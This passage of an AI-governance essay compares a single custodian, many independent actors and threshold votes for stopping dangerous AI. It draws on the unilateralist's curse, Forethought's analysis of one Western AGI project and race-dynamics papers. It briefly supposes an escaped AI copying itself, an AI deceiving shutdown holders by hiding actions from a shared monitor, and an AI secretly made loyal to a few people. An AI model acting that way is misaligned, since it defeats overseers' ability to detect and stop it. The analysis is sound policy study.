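The same formula applies to building AI. If 10 labs could each release a dangerous model, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would release it. Scattered control therefore makes both wrongful stops and wrongful releases more likely, and a wrongful release is often harder to reverse.

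When action needs everybody's agreement, the error is too little action rather than too much. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling, citing the UN Security Council, where one permanent member's veto can defeat a resolution. A shutdown that needs 20 operators to agree depends on the one who thinks the danger is least serious.

They propose that people in such situations hold back from acting alone, and discuss several ways to do so. Holders could share their evidence first, though this may take too long or reveal secrets. Each could demand stronger evidence before acting, just as a sensible bidder offers less at an auction with many rivals. In one of their models, a lone holder should act whenever a step looks better than doing nothing, but with four holders, each should act only if it looks better by at least one standard deviation of their error. Holders could also follow the law, hold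 a majority vote, or let one person decide.

In their simulations of 5 people, a majority vote did nearly as well as knowing the truth. Leaving the decision to the tallest member also removed most of the loss, because height is unrelated to how highly someone rates the step. A single custodian would remove the curse in the same way, but nobody else's judgement would correct its errors and biases.

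Bostrom and colleagues admit that history is awkward for their argument, because people who defied their contemporaries started much of what we now call progress. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, emphasizes this concession.

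The concession also matters for AI. An employee who reveals that a lab has hidden a dangerous test result acts alone, as OpenAI did when it paused while its rivals carried on. A rule that discouraged people from acting alone should cover releasing or copying dangerous models, which nobody can reverse, but not warnings or short pauses.

### The case for one custodian

The simplest advantage of a single decision-maker is speed. In August 1945 Truman stopped further atomic bombing in a day, and in 2026 Lutnick cut off two models in an evening. The UN debated the control of atomic energy for six months in 1946 and ended with a plan that the Soviet Union refused. If an escaped AI could copy itself within hours, perhaps only someone who did not need to consult anyone could respond in time.

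A custodian who controlled every lab would also have no rival to fear. In the two-lab example, the labs earn the same in total whether they race or pause, so a single owner of both would pause however small the expected loss. The owner would not have to guess what either lab was doing.

No realistic custodian would have the second advantage in full. An American official in charge of every American lab would still have to compete with Chinese labs, just as Truman faced a Soviet bomb programme that he could not stop. A world custodian would remove that rivalry, but no country has offered to accept one.

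Some people have proposed a national version. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The programme would be modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

### One Western project or several

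Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI, compares one AGI project with several on three counts in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

Merging the Western labs into one project would remove much of the pressure to race one another, although teams inside the project could still compete. It would also end some useful rivalry, since companies check one another's systems and publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their rivals. The effect on China is harder to predict. If pooling chips gave the United States a larger lead, it would have more room to slow down when the work became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own labs, and politicians who had set up the project to beat China would find it hard to pause.

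The second issue is theft. A single project would give thieves fewer security systems to break into and could draw on the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, and might have more staff and buildings than any current lab. Forethought expects stealing from it would be harder, but more people would try.

A third concern is the concentration of power. When there are several projects, companies compete to sell good models to the public, and rival experts can expose one another's wrongdoing. A single project would give a small group the best AI, close ties to the government, and little reason to share. Forethought worries most about a coup, partly because fewer outsiders could tell if someone had secretly made the AI loyal to a few people. The project's designers could add rules and independent oversight, but Forethought has seen no plan that would stop a very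 powerful project from ignoring them.

Forethought's best guess is that a single project is "probably net bad", mainly because of this third danger, but it is very unsure. It puts the chance of disaster from AI escaping human control below 10%, and accepts that someone who put it much higher might prefer a single project. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the choice between them.

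The disagreement is therefore largely about whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than a few people using it to control everyone else. The American monopoly on the bomb in the 1940s did not require weighing those dangers against each other, because Truman could not use atomic weapons to govern Americans. A government could, by contrast, use advanced AI to watch its citizens and to replace officials and soldiers who refused orders.

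### Why a race for superintelligence may defeat its purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, criticise the case for a national project on its own terms. People who want the United States to race assume that the first country with superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, will be able to overpower all the others, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, racing exposes a country to three dangers.

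A rival that expects to be overpowered has a reason to attack first, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also argue. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because spies might steal the work and erase the lead, and if they could not, the rival's remaining option would be to attack. Moving everything to a few secure sites would make such an attack easier.

Losing control of the AI also becomes more likely. A lead would be decisive only if AI improved so suddenly that nobody else could catch up, and such a sudden improvement would leave researchers little time to learn how to control it. Finally, Katzke and Futerman argue that the project could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect, because whoever controlled an AI able to defeat foreign armies would have the same advantage over their own country.

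Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar conclusion and add that either side could misjudge who is ahead. Inspectors can count missiles, but nobody can reliably measure an AI's military value, so two countries might each believe they would win a war. They see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, so an American project founded to win the race could start it.

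Katzke and Futerman conclude that two governments that understood all this would face a trust dilemma, in which each holds back if it trusts the other to do the same. Suppose that joint restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race between them is worth 1, while racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth nothing. A country should then hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is greater than one in nine. Even quite poor inspections could provide that much confidence.

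That result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If a government valued racing alone at 9, because it expected to win and to keep control, it would need to be more than 50% confident. Above 10, it would race whatever the other did.

Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It considers both outcomes the worst possible, so it builds. The example assumes no agreement, and a good inspection regime could bring the 20% below 10%. But it shows that a government might race even when it understands the risk, and that its confidence in its own engineers would matter as much as its expectations about China.

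The argument is strongest against a project meant to win a race and weaker against a custodian whose job is to stop work, since a rival has little to fear from a lab that isn't advancing. The danger to democracy would remain if the custodian also kept the most capable AI for itself.

### Requiring several holders to agree

A middle option between one decision-maker and a crowd in which anyone can act is to require a fixed number of holders to agree before a stop takes effect. Forethought suggests something close to this for new models. Several companies would keep competing, but a central body would have to approve the training of any much more capable AI. A single project could also be limited to early training and safety testing, while private companies adapted and sold its models. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a collaboration between governments, though Forethought,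 which published it, describes most of the series as unfinished.

The table compares five rules for a group of 10 holders. Each holder decides independently and calls for a stop in 5% of harmless scares and 70% of real dangers. The last two columns show how many holders it would take to misuse the power and how many an AI would have to deceive to prevent a stop.

| Rule | False alarms | Real dangers stopped | Holders needed to misuse it | Holders an AI must deceive |
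|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder decides for all | 5% | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| Any 1 of 10 | 40% | Almost 100% | 1 | 10 |
| Any 3 of 10 | 1% | 99.8% | 3 | 8 |
| Any 6 of 10 | Under 0.01% | 85% | 6 | 5 |
| All 10 | Almost none | 3% | 10 | 1 |

Under these assumptions, a rule that any three members can order a stop is better than a single custodian in every column. It produces fewer false alarms, misses fewer real dangers, and is harder to abuse or deceive. It might even be quicker, because the group can act as soon as any three members answer, whereas General Groves could reach neither of the two men he needed in August 1945.

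Requiring more holders to agree makes the power harder to misuse but easier for an AI to block. If any three holders can order a stop, someone who wants to shut down a competitor needs to persuade only three of them. A low number makes sense if a wrongful stop is short and reversible. For irreversible steps, such as publishing a powerful model's weights, it would be safer to require nearly all holders to consent.

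The advantage shrinks if the holders rely on the same information. If all 10 decide alike half the time, the three-holder rule stops 85% of real dangers and causes a false alarm in 3% of harmless scares. If they always decide alike, the rule does no better than one person. An AI could deceive all 10 at once by hiding its actions from a monitor they all relied on, so each holder would need its own way of checking, including testers with separate access to the system.

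Holders also have to be independent in other ways. Britain gave up its veto over the bomb while it needed American aid. Ten officials whom one president could dismiss would amount to one holder, and ten companies that bought their chips from the same supplier might too.

The group's vote would also be worthless if an outvoted lab could keep its machines running, because the shutdown would again be a weakest-link task. Within one country, a law could require operators to comply. Barrett points out that no world government can enforce an agreement between countries, so members must have reasons of their own to keep it. Neither China nor the United States is likely to let foreign governments switch off its data centres.

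Engineers have proposed chips that stop working without regular authorisation. With such chips, the group's decision could take effect without anyone having to obey it. If a chip needed approval from 8 of the 10 holders each month, any three could stop it by doing nothing, as Truman could hold back the bomb. But if three holders lost their keys or fell out with the others, the chips running hospitals and banks would stop too. A safer version would apply only to the largest training clusters, where an unwanted halt would delay a new model but leave existing services running.
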